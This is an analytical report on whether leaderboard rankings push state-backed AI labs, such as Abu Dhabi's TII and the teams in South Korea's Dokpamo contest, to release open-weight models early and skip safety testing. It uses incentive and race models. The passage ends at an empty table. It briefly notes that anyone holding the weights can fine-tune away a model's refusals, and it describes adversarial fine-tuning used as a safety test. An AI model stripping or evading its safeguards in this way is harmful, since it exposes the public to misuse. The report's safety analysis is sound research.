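# Leaderboard Prestige and Open-Weight Releases by State-Backed AI Labs

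## State-backed labs, open weights and public rankings

A state-backed AI lab is a developer whose model work depends substantially on government money, computing power or ownership. Several of these labs give their models away by publishing the files that make up the trained models. Many announce a release by citing the model's place on a leaderboard, a public table that ranks models by their scores on set tests. In May 2023, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi announced that its model Falcon 40B had come first on one such table. TII's *UAE’s Falcon 40B Dominates Leaderboard* (2023) said the model had secured the United Arab Emirates "a seat at the table" in generative AI.

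Does the wish to rank well drive the decision to release a model, or the date of the release? And does that pressure push aside safety tests that the lab would otherwise have finished first? A yes to both rests on a causal claim with three links:

1. Rank matters to the funder. A ministry or other public body gives money, computing power or favour partly on the strength of a leaderboard place.
2. Rank changes the release. The lab publishes a model that it would have kept back, or publishes it sooner than it would have done.
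3. The release displaces testing. Safety work that the lab would have completed stays undone because the model went out when it did.

The claim fails if any one of these links fails. A government may value a high rank and still fund a lab committed to open science that would have published everything anyway. A lab may rush out a model for the sake of its rank without skipping any safety tests, because it had planned none. Each link also needs different evidence: funding rules and scoring schemes for the first, release dates for the second, and records of testing for the third.

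### Forms of state backing

The simplest form of state-backed lab is a government research institute, such as TII, which builds the Falcon models. TII belongs to the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body. A state university can also house a lab. The Institute of Foundation Models, which builds the K2 models, is part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which the government of Abu Dhabi founded.

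South Korea works through private companies, which compete for state computing power in a contest that eliminates teams in rounds. The Korean journalist 서 (2026) reported in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)* that four teams remained in August 2026. LG AI Research and SK Telecom come from large corporate groups, while Upstage and Motif Technologies are start-ups. An international index accounts for 25 of the 100 points in that round.

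The category of state-backed labs has no sharp boundary. LG, for example, was publishing its own models before the Korean contest began and would presumably continue without it, so whether it "depends substantially" on the state is a judgement about degree. State help also comes in forms that are hard to add up, such as a shareholding, a purchase contract or cheap electricity. For the causal claim, though, the size of the public share matters less than its terms, such as whether a lab receives its budget regardless of its score or a company loses its processors if it finishes last.

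### What a release gives away

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. They determine how it turns an input into an output, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of access. At one end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Further along, people use it through a chat application or their own software, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. An open-weight release goes further, because the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

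The common label "open source" overstates what people get with an open-weight model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can rebuild a model from its weights alone, because that also takes the training data and code. A fully open release includes both, along with intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The difference also matters for rankings, because outsiders can search released training data for the test questions but can only look for indirect signs of them if they have just the weights.

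Governments have reasons unrelated to rank for publishing weights. Researchers and companies with little money can build on a model they could not afford to train, and Bengio and colleagues mention adaptation to under-resourced languages as one use. Users can also run the model on their own computers without sending sensitive data elsewhere. Because these motives would lead to the same release, anyone who argues that rank drove a particular one has to account for them.

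A developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them. A hosting site can take the model down, which stops casual users, but copies that others have already downloaded remain. The operator of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch to it. Licence terms offer little protection. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models in China, despite a licence that forbade it.

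Safeguards are also weaker. Most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model (train it further on new examples) until it stops refusing. Users sometimes do this by accident while adapting a model for a harmless purpose. How much this matters depends on what the model can do. For a weak model, the marginal risk (the risk a release adds beyond that of models and tools already available) may be close to zero. A developer has to assess that risk before releasing the weights.

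### How tests become a rank

Hugging Face, an American company whose website hosts models for download, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard from 2023. The leaderboard ranked only downloadable models, so a lab had to release its model to be listed. Hugging Face's *FAQ* gave two practical reasons for this rule: the owner of a closed model can change it without notice, which would make an old score meaningless, and Hugging Face re-ran every test on its own computers, which it could not do without the weights. An earlier version of the *FAQ* also gave a reason of principle, "openness is cool".

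Hugging Face ran each model that users submitted through a fixed set of tests, using the same software and settings for every model. In 2023 there were four tests: school science questions, common-sense inference, a broad multiple-choice exam called MMLU, and a test of truthful answers. The second version of the leaderboard, which opened in June 2024, used six harder tests: reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard), instruction-following (IFEval), competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), multi-step reasoning over stories (MuSR) and professional knowledge (MMLU-Pro).

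Each raw score then went through a correction for guessing. If $s$ is the raw percentage and $c$ the percentage that random guessing would earn, the corrected score is

$$100 \times \frac{s - c}{100 - c}.$$

Correcting for guessing turns a raw score of 75 on a test with two options per question into 50. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, 75 becomes about 72, and on MATH, which has no options to guess from, it stays at 75. The leaderboard ranked models by the average of their six corrected scores. As Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* acknowledged, the correction in effect changes the weight of each test in that average. One more raw point adds two corrected points on a two-option test but one on MATH.

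Small choices of this kind can change a model's rank substantially, so an exact position is a rather fragile thing for a lab to advertise. In February 2025 Hugging Face found that its software had been rejecting correct mathematical answers because of their formatting, and it rescored 3,751 submissions. According to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, some models moved more than 200 places, although the models themselves had not changed.

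The leaderboard closed soon afterwards. Kearns (2026) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that it no longer accepted submissions as of 13 March 2025, by which time its second version had scored 4,576 models. Its creators explained that the six tests were obsolete because they did not assess the newer skills of extended reasoning and acting as an agent. On 14 March, burtenshaw called the leaderboard "completed, retired, dead" in a post on Hugging Face's site.

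The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (AAII), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, instead combines several tests into one weighted average and covers closed models as well as open-weight ones. It can include closed models because the company can test them through the same paid connection that customers use. South Korea's contest used version 4.1.1, which had nine tests. The weights below come from Artificial Analysis's announcement of version 4.1 (2026). The August update to 4.1.1 changed some of the grading but not the weights.

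| Test in AAII 4.1.1 | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Tasks from real occupations | 20% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Coding and other work at a computer's command line | 16% |
| τ³-Banking | Using software tools to handle bank customers' requests | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions across many fields | 12% |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual accuracy (8%) and not making answers up (4%) | 12% |
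| SciCode | Programming for scientific problems | 8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Hard science questions | 6% |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 6% |
| CritPt | Reasoning in physics | 6% |

Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. Version 4.1.1 lasted from August to September 2026, and by the time version 5.0.1 arrived in November, none of the nine tests remained in the same form. The current index is also mostly in English. Artificial Analysis measures other languages, including Arabic and Korean, in a separate index that does not count towards the main score. A lab whose public purpose is to serve Arabic or Korean speakers therefore gets no credit in the main score for serving them well.

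The two designs bear differently on the second link. The Open LLM Leaderboard ranked only models with downloadable weights, so a lab that wanted a rank had a direct reason to release them. The same rule makes the leaderboard poor evidence of motive, since every model on it was downloadable, whatever its makers wanted. AAII has no such rule and also scores closed models, though releasing weights may still bring a lab better publicity. In June 2026 the leading closed model scored 60 and the best open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3, scored 44, and Artificial Analysis named the open-weight leaders separately. A developer well below the top score can therefore rank first among open models, but only by releasing its weights.

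Neither ranking gave credit for safety in the sense that matters for the third link. None of the nine tests in AAII 4.1.1 or the six in the second Open LLM Leaderboard checks whether a model refuses harmful requests or could help with an attack. The tests do not reliably reward caution either. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) observes that several of the Open LLM Leaderboard's tests generally give no credit for answering "I don't know", so a model gains by guessing. Safety rankings do exist, such as HELM-Safety, which *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) describes as scoring models on risks such as violence, fraud and harassment. A lab could choose to boast of its place there instead.

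### Safety testing and crowding out

A pre-release safety evaluation is a test for harmful behaviour or dangerous abilities that a lab finishes before it publishes a model's weights, and whose results could still change the release decision. A test finished the day before the upload does not qualify if the lab will release the model regardless of the results. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to closed models they released in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons.

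There are two main types of safety test. A content-safety test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. It includes harmless requests because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. A dangerous-capability test assesses whether a model could materially help with severe harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

The second type matters more for open weights, because anyone who downloads a model can train away its refusals. A good content-safety score therefore describes the model as released, which may not be how users run it. Testers of an open-weight model should attack it as a malicious user would. OpenAI did this in 2025, when it fine-tuned its gpt-oss models for harmful purposes and reported that even these versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. No common standard requires other developers to do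 the same.

Crowding out, as the term is used in the third link, happens when the pursuit of rank leads a lab to skip safety testing it would otherwise have done. It is hard to observe because it depends on something that did not happen. An outsider usually starts with a release that includes little or no safety information, and this can come about in four different ways.

The lab may have done no testing, or it may have tested after the release, which can improve the next model but could not have stopped this one. It may have tested narrowly, for example by checking refusals in English for a model meant mainly for speakers of another language, or by running a content-safety test but no dangerous-capability test. Or it may have tested properly and published nothing. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released the weights of its Llama 4 models without a public assessment against its own safety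 framework. Meta does not promise in the framework to publish one, so outsiders cannot tell from its absence whether Meta tested the models thoroughly or not at all.

A lab that completed its testing but kept it private failed to be open, though the testing was not crowded out. In the other three histories, some testing had not been done when the model was released. The lab may have been rushing to claim a rank, but it may also have lacked money or specialists in biological and cyber risks, had no legal duty to test, or sincerely judged the model too weak to be dangerous. A dated internal test plan with items dropped as the launch approached would come close to settling why the testing was missing. Without one, the best substitute is to compare labs with similar means, some under pressure to rank and some not, or to compare one lab's releases with and without a ranking at stake.

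## What theory predicts when a lab is judged by its rank

AI leaderboards are recent, but governments and employees have worked under published scores for decades, and social scientists have studied how they respond. Research on country rankings mainly addresses the first link, whether rank matters to a funder. The economics of incentives addresses the third link by showing when rewarding one task draws effort away from another. Models of technological races add time pressure, which connects the date of a release to the testing done before it.

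### Country rankings and prestige

Kelley and Simmons (2019) define "global performance indicators" as the public ratings and rankings of states that international bodies and others regularly issue. They attribute the indicators' influence mainly to repeated comparison, which affects governments because they care about their own reputation and their country's. An organisation with no power to pay or punish a government can therefore still influence it by ranking it.

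*The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) explains how the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index influenced governments. The index ranked countries by how cheaply and quickly a firm could deal with their regulations. Investors treated a high rank as a sign of a well-run economy. Voters and local firms could use the index to compare their government with others, and a low rank on one part of it reflected badly on the officials responsible for that part. Even a government that doubted the index would have reason to respond, as long as it expected others to believe it.

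The researchers tested the investor part of this mechanism on 150 American investment professionals, who read four economic facts about an unnamed country and rated how likely they were to recommend investing there. Those who were also told that the country ranked 30th gave ratings about 1.1 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than those told that it ranked 130th. People who saw no rank answered much like those who saw the good one, which suggests that the bad rank lowered ratings and the good rank hardly raised them. If people who follow AI react similarly, a lab has less to gain from a high rank than its press releases suggest, and good reason to stay off leaderboards where it would rank low.

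India is the best-documented case of a government changing its behavior to climb the index. Narendra Modi, who became prime minister in 2014, promised to lift the country into the top 50, and later the top 30. About a month after he announced the effort, the government's industrial policy department published 46 proposals that matched the index's components almost item for item. One reform cut the time to register a company from 27 days to 1. The government also began to rank India's own states on a 98-point plan, which passed the pressure on to local officials.

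The early results disappointed the government. According to Brookings' *How one country responded to disappointing Doing Business scores*, India rose only from 142nd to 130th in the 2015 report, and the World Bank explained that businesses had not noticed the reforms. The government then surveyed firms and learned, for example, that architects in Delhi still needed approval from up to ten agencies for a construction permit. The city acted on most of the resulting recommendations. By October 2018 India had risen from 183rd to 52nd on construction permits, although the index measured conditions only in Delhi and Mumbai.

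Doshi and colleagues accept that Modi would have been a reformer without the index, but argue that the ranking influenced which reforms he chose. They find the same pattern elsewhere. More than 50 countries had reform committees that used the index's data, and these countries rose about 1.03 places per reform, against 0.55 for the others. The average effect of publishing a full ranking, which the Bank first did in 2006, was small. After allowing for the existing trend, the researchers detected it in only two of four measures of how hard it was to start a business. The equivalent in AI would be a lab that was going to release models anyway but chose which ones and when with a leaderboard in mind.

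Governments hoped that a better rank would bring investment, but some also wanted the rank for its own sake. King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia declared in 2006 that he wanted his country in the top ten by 2010, and that no Middle Eastern country should have a better investment climate by 2007. Such prestige is relative, so a country can lose it because a rival improves. In a separate experiment, Indian citizens who learned that China ranked high considered India's own rank more important. A government that spends for prestige should therefore favour projects whose results foreigners can see and compare. It should also care about timing, because a rival's next release may erase the gain.

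The parallel with AI has limits. The World Bank lends money and has long-standing relations with ministries, whereas private companies run the leaderboards described above. The Bank also ranked countries directly, but a leaderboard ranks models, so a country shares the credit only if its government has tied its name to the lab. Prestige also depends on trust in the ranking, and the Bank dropped the Doing Business report in September 2021 after a series of reviews and audits.

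### One measured task and one unmeasured task

A government that responds to a ranking may neglect whatever the ranking leaves out. Bisbee, Hollyer and colleagues (2019), in *The Millennium Development Goals and Education*, looked for this effect after the United Nations set a target for primary schooling but none for secondary schooling. Across 114 countries, they found that governments shifted towards primary education and away from secondary. They found no evidence that the target worked through foreign aid, so it may have influenced governments without a financial incentive.

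Their theory also predicts which governments should make this shift. A government receives a benefit for reaching the target. If it already meets the target, it changes nothing. If reaching the target would lose it so much support at home that it fell from power, it ignores the target. Only governments between these extremes increase the measured service and cut the unmeasured one. By the same reasoning, a leaderboard should distort the priorities of labs that have a notable place within reach, and have little effect on labs that are far ahead or too far behind to reach one.

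Bisbee and colleagues also predicted, and found, a larger effect where governments answer least to their citizens. If that holds for AI, a ranking should matter more in Abu Dhabi than in South Korea. But the two governments fund their labs so differently that comparing them directly would prove little.

The general theory comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which studies an agent, such as an employee, who divides effort among several tasks for a principal, such as an employer. Its leading example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores, and who may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking because the tests do not cover them.

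Here the agent is a lab and the principal is its funder. Let $t_1$ be the lab's effort on its leaderboard score and $t_2$ its effort on safety testing. The funder observes a score $x = t_1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is luck, and pays $\alpha x + \beta$. The fixed budget is $\beta$, and $\alpha$ is the reward per point. The funder cannot observe $t_2$, so it cannot reward it. The lab's payoff, after an allowance for risk, is

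$$U = \alpha t_1 + \beta - C(t_1,t_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}r\alpha^2\sigma^2.$$

$C$ is the lab's cost of effort, including staff time and computing power. The last term is the cost of an uncertain income. In it, $r$ is the lab's dislike of risk and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the luck. This term does not depend on effort, so it does not affect how the lab divides its time.

Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for people who do some work without a reward for it, because they take pleasure in the work. A lab whose staff care about safety would likewise do some testing unpaid. If it does some of both tasks, it increases each until one more unit brings no further gain:

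$$\alpha = C_1, \qquad 0 = C_2.$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of one more unit of score work and of testing. Differentiating both conditions shows what a higher reward does to testing:

$$\frac{dt_2}{d\alpha} = -\frac{C_{12}}{C_{11}C_{22}-C_{12}^2}.$$

The denominator is positive if costs rise more and more steeply with effort, as Holmstrom and Milgrom assume. The sign of the effect therefore depends on $C_{12}$, which measures how much extra score work raises the cost of one more unit of testing. $C_{12}$ is positive if the same engineers and processors do both jobs, and a higher reward for the score then reduces testing. If the jobs do not compete for these resources, $C_{12}$ is zero and the reward does not change testing.

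A funder who values testing should take the loss into account. Each extra unit of score work displaces $C_{12}/C_{22}$ units of testing. If the score contains no luck, the best reward is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}},$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the funder of one more unit of score work and of testing. The best reward can be zero even though the funder can measure the score perfectly.

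In the extreme case, the lab's costs depend only on its total effort, $t_1 + t_2$, and any reward for the score drives testing to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a principal who needs the unmeasured task done should then pay a fixed sum. They use this result to explain why home renovation contracts seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to observe. A homeowner cannot measure care or attention to detail, and a bonus for speed would reduce both. Commercial builders do work under such incentives, because their customers can specify and monitor quality. A funder who cannot check safety testing faces the same problem as the homeowner and should be wary of rewarding an early release.

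Safety testing is hard for outsiders to measure because, as Özcan and colleagues observe, they cannot verify that a developer has followed its own safety framework. But a ministry that funds a model has more power, because it can ask for the test results before it pays.

That suggests one way to reward a score without losing the testing is to measure the testing too. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that manufacturers who pay workers by the piece often monitor quality carefully. India corrected its ranking of states in a similar way. The 2015 version gave no weight to what businesses reported, but in 2018 the government made their feedback a substantial part of the score. However, measuring only part of a neglected task can shift the neglect to the parts that aren't measured. A leaderboard that added a content-safety test would reward refusals, and labs might then spend less on dangerous-capability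 tests.

Another remedy is to divide the work between separate staff. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer with two workers does best to give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the tasks that are hardest. The employer can then tie the first worker's pay closely to results without drawing effort away from the second worker's tasks. A lab can copy this by creating a safety team with its own budget and processors. But the team still needs the finished model for some weeks before the upload, and separate staffing doesn't provide that time. The team's independence protects the testing only if the team can delay the release or the funder forbids an upload until the tests are complete.

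A reward for the score can increase testing if $C_{12}$ is negative. Software that runs capability tests can also run content-safety tests, so a lab that builds it for the leaderboard can do some safety work with less effort. The saving in effort is probably smaller for dangerous-capability tests, which may need specialists in biology or cyberattacks. If a lab would have done no testing even on a fixed budget, $t_2$ starts at zero and the reward cannot reduce it.

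### Race models

The incentive model has no rival labs, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability $s$. If disaster is avoided, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to a rival. A disaster leaves every team with 0, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes.

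Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and suppose that the leader is ahead by $\Delta$ and chooses safety $s$. The follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$, which gives it an expected payoff of about $s - \Delta$. If it stays behind, it expects $(1-e)s$. Overtaking pays when

$$s - \Delta > (1-e)s, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

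The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of at most $\Delta/e$. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster is 80%. Safety falls to zero when there is no lead.

*Racing to the precipice* finds that adding teams can make a race more dangerous, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Less obviously, it finds that the danger also grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. Leaderboards publish this kind of information. If the result carries over, we would expect labs to take the fewest precautions when the top scores are close.

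This result may not carry over to leaderboards, because a leaderboard place is a much smaller prize that lasts only until a better model appears, and a bad release need not ruin everyone. In *To regulate or not* (2019), another race model, developers who follow safety procedures pay a cost and advance more slowly, but those who skip them bear the risk themselves, which gives them a selfish reason for caution. At the other extreme, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a catastrophe that would hit all players alike. Because the harm is the same for everyone, it cancels out when each player compares its options, and both sides deploy early as if the risk did not exist. With open weights, much of the harm would probably fall on the public, so a lab's caution depends on how much weight it gives to harm to strangers.

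Other authors dispute that racing is inevitable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the common comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that racers may overestimate the prize, and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, with a risk of disaster whenever technology is ahead of safety. In this model, holding back can be an equilibrium, meaning neither firm gains by changing course alone. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patience favour that outcome, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as development.

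According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), racing can be sustained when risk is low but not when it is high, and restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. The finding on hidden capabilities is in tension with Armstrong and colleagues' result on information, because public scores may help labs see whether their rivals are holding back. Theory alone therefore does not settle whether a leaderboard makes a race more dangerous. If low risk sustains racing, labs whose models trail the best should race hardest because they have little to fear from their own releases, but the testing they skip may also matter least.

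### What waiting costs

An example with invented numbers shows how the pace of rivals can change a lab's decision. Suppose a lab has finished a model that would take first place today. First place is worth 10 units to the lab now and loses 1 unit of that value each week as rivals release their own models. Safety testing takes 6 weeks. If the lab releases now, it gets 10. If it tests first, it gets 4 plus whatever value it puts on the testing, so it waits only if that value is above 6.

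If the rivals move twice as fast, the place loses 2 units a week, and its full value of 10 is gone after five weeks, before the six-week wait ends. The lab now waits only if it values testing above 10. A lab that values testing at 8 would have tested at the slower pace but skips testing at the faster one. Its staff, budget and opinion of safety are the same in both cases, so this is crowding out in the strict sense.

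How much a lab values testing depends partly on whose losses it counts. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, writes a private lab's payoff as profit minus the share of the harm from its release that the lab takes into account. Commey also shows that withholding a model delays only people who cannot get a similar one another way. Faster rivals may therefore reduce the harm that a delay prevents, as well as increase what the lab loses by waiting. A lab that releases early because a delay would prevent little harm has made a judgement about marginal risk, but outsiders could easily mistake it for a lab chasing rank.

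The example assumes that the prize shrinks steadily. In a contest with a scoring date, delay doesn't reduce the prize until that date passes, and then the lab loses all of it. A lab that finishes its model eight weeks before the date can test for six weeks and keep the whole prize, but one that finishes three weeks before would lose it by running the same tests. The lab may also be able to earn its rank before it releases the weights. On AAII, for instance, it can claim a place with a closed model and publish the weights after testing, unless it wants to be first among open-weight models.

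Prestige can also be a reason to wait. Suppose a public failure would lower the lab's standing by 40 units, and testing cuts the chance of one from 25% to 5%. Testing then prevents an expected loss of 8 units, which is enough by itself to make the lab wait at the slower pace, but not at the faster one. This motive is stronger when people are likely to notice failures and blame the lab. Outsiders may publish embarrassing results within days of the upload, but serious misuse may come much later, through a copy that someone else has altered, and be hard to trace to the original developer.

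A leaderboard could also remove the conflict altogether by listing only models with completed safety tests. The lab could not then collect its 10 units before week 6, so it would gain nothing by uploading early.

### Observations that would test each link

Boasting about a rank is weak evidence for any of the links, because a lab that would have published everything anyway has just as much reason to advertise a good score. The observations in the middle column of the table are more useful, because a lab that ignored rankings would be unlikely to produce them.

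| Link | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rank matters to the funder | Written rules tie money or computing power to a leaderboard place. A lab's support rises or falls after its rank does. | The lab's budget is the same after a poor result as after a good one. The funder keeps supporting labs that never enter a ranking. |
| Rank changes the release | Releases bunch just before scoring dates. A lab publishes weights that it had kept closed when a ranking starts to require them, or holds back models that would place badly. | The lab keeps to a schedule that it announced before it knew its scores. It publishes weak models as readily as strong ones, and did so before any ranking was at stake. |
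| The release displaces testing | Dated plans show that the lab dropped or shortened tests as the launch approached. The same lab tests less when a high place is within reach than when it is not. | The lab tests equally thoroughly, or equally little, whether or not a rank is at stake. It gives up a first place in order to finish its tests. |

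## South Korea's contest for public computing power

South Korea offers the most direct evidence on the first link, because its government uses a leaderboard score in deciding who gets public computing power. The Ministry of Science and ICT runs the Independent AI Foundation Model project, which Koreans shorten to "Dokpamo". A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can adapt to particular jobs. The ministry supplies the competing teams with processors and data, and reduces the number of teams about every six months. Yet in the second evaluation, in August 2026, the team with the highest AAII score finished last overall and was eliminated.

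### The terms of the call

The ministry invited applications on 20 June 2025. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Korean-Style ChatGPT in the Works*, it wanted models with at least 95 percent of the performance of global models released in the previous six months. A team could therefore improve and still fall further short of the target if foreign labs improved faster. The ministry planned to choose up to five teams. Each would start with about 500 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips used to train models) and could eventually receive more than 1,000. Each could also receive up to 10 billion won a year towards jointly bought data, 3 to 5 billion won for data of its own, and up to 2 billion won a year towards hiring researchers from abroad.

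The reported terms rewarded open weights but did not require every team to publish them. The ministry described the future models as "open source-oriented", and its share of a team's costs depended partly on how open the team made its model. The ministry also planned to count derivative models, the versions that other developers build from a team's release, and few people can build those without the weights. A team could perhaps have stayed in the contest with a closed model, but it would probably have lost money and points.

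Fifteen groups applied by the 21 July deadline. A week earlier, Bae Kyung-hoon, soon to be the minister, told parliament that the core of the project was to secure good domestic models and an open environment in which start-ups, smaller firms and universities could use them. The Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition Ignites for Sovereign AI Development* quotes him and also mentions that SK Telecom had just released an open-source model.

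On 4 August 2025 the ministry chose Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, and turned down Motif Technologies. It thought highly of the winners' plans to let other companies use the models commercially, as The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* reports. The GPU award for the rest of the year was either 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 1,024 of the older H100s. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud received no GPUs at first because they were leasing chips to the project.

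This history weakens part of the second link. The teams had offered open releases in their applications, and the state paid more for openness, months before the ministry added a leaderboard to its scoring. The wish to rank well is therefore not needed to explain why they published weights, though it could still have affected when they published them and in what condition.

Officials were paying attention to rank early, though. In September 2025, slides from NIA (2025), the National Information Society Agency, showed LG's EXAONE 4.0 in 11th place and Upstage's Solar Pro 2 in 14th on Artificial Analysis's table. That December, the ministry told the president that it would release a home-grown model as open source and aim to lift it into the world's top ten, according to MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025). The national plan for 2026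 to 2028, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), sets out a vision of South Korea as one of the top three AI powers. Unlike the 95 percent target, which concerns a model's quality, the top-ten goal requires a lab to outrank its competitors.

### The first evaluation

The five teams showed their models at a public event in Seoul on 30 December 2025, and the ministry announced the results on 15 January 2026. Benchmarks (standardised tests) counted for 40 points, the judgement of ten outside experts for 35 and trials by users for 25. According to the Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, ten of the benchmark points came from NIA's own tests of mathematics, reasoning, long texts, reliability and safety. Another 20 came from 13 widely used tests, on which the ministry compared each model with the world's best, and the other 10 from tests of each team's particular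 targets. The experts read technical reports and training logs, and 49 professional users tried websites that ran on the models.

LG led in all three parts and scored 90.2 points in total, against an average of 79.7. NC AI came last. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, the other four teams should then have advanced, but the ministry also removed Naver Cloud. Naver had taken its vision and audio encoders from the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba. These encoders turn images and sound into a form a language model can use. The ministry wanted teams to start from freshly initialised weights and train them on their own data. It allowed foreign designs but not borrowed weights, even in auxiliary components. SemiAnalysis reports that the ministry settled this rule only after the teams had submitted their models. Naver therefore had some cause for complaint, but it accepted the decision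 and did not reapply.

The ministry treated originality as a condition of entry and was willing to disqualify a team that failed it, even one with a sufficient score. Safety was one subject within a ten-point test, and the reported rules set no minimum score for it. The ministry could have disqualified teams for publishing weights before finishing their safety tests, just as it could for borrowing encoders, but its conditions did not cover early publication.

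With two teams gone instead of one, the ministry changed its plan and held an extra call, which Motif won on 20 February 2026. Motif's group proposed to open everything, including weights, code and optimisation libraries, and received 768 B200s. The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Technologies Selected in Additional Dokpamo Call, Aiming for "World-Class AI"* reports that Kim Kyung-man, the ministry's head of AI policy, spoke at the briefing of "a sense of urgency" about the strong models appearing abroad and expected the companies to speed up. The ministry also announced that the next evaluation would include "global leaderboard criteria".

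### The price of an index point

The criterion was the AAII, and the ministry commissioned Artificial Analysis to test the four remaining models. The index counted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points, and NIA's tests for the other 15. Expert evaluation was still worth 35 points and user evaluation 25, but usability now accounted for 15 of the experts' points, up from 10, and a panel of 185 citizens joined the professional users.

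Motif 3 scored 47.4 on the index, by the figure that 유 (2026), in *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은*, reports. It earned 11.9 programme points, which fits a simple proportion:

$$47.4 \times \frac{25}{100} = 11.85.$$

The four-team average of 9.48 fits the same rule, allowing for rounding in the other scores, so each index point was worth 0.25 programme points. This is the reward per point of score, $\alpha$ in the incentive model above, and the ministry fixed it in advance.

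The ministry also used this one company's index to judge the project as a whole against the best models. According to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match*, the ministry explained that 95 percent of frontier performance would have meant an AAII score above 57.

Safety had a price too, though a less certain one. NIA tested seven areas: mathematics, knowledge, long texts, safety, reliability, Korean and following instructions. If all seven counted equally, which is an assumption, safety was worth

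$$\frac{15}{7} \approx 2.1$$

programme points, or about as much as 8.6 index points. The same assumption gives safety 2 points in the first evaluation, when NIA had five areas and 10 points. Its share hardly changed when the leaderboard came in.

A team deciding where to assign its engineers would care more about how many points it could still gain in a category than about the category's total value. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* reports NIA scores ranging from 12.7 out of 15 for Motif to 13.4 for SK Telecom. That 0.7-point gap covered all seven areas, and a team could gain as much with 3 more index points. Even if safety had accounted for the whole gap, it would have mattered far less than the AAII, where the best and worst teams were 4 points apart and every team earned less than half of the available points.

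High NIA scores may mean that all four teams took the tested kind of safety seriously, perhaps because the state was going to grade it. If so, measuring the neglected task worked as a remedy, which would be evidence against crowding out. An easy test would also produce high scores, however. The experts gave some credit for safety too, since the ministry said that LG's model did well on reliability and risk management. But these were scores in a funding contest, and nobody reported that a low one could have held back a release.

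### Motif's first place and elimination

Seo reported the index results on 13 August. Motif 3 scored 47, Upstage's Solar Open 2 scored 37, SK Telecom's A.X K2 scored 35 and LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 31. LG had led the benchmarks in January but was now last on the new index, which suggests that the rankings depend a good deal on the choice of test.

Five days later the ministry eliminated Motif. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that at the same briefing the ministry said Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and was the best model from any country outside the United States and China. The ministry had promised the president a top-ten model for 2026, and Motif was the team that had supplied one.

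At first the ministry did not publish each team's scores. It said that after the first round the winner had gained more recognition than its scores warranted, while the other companies risked a stigma. Critics replied that the public was paying. The ministry released the best score in each category on 20 August. It released the full results on 27 August, after Motif had objected and the other teams had agreed. The table combines Money Today's category figures with those in *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*, a column by the Gachon University lecturer 이 (2026).

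| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Best score | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|
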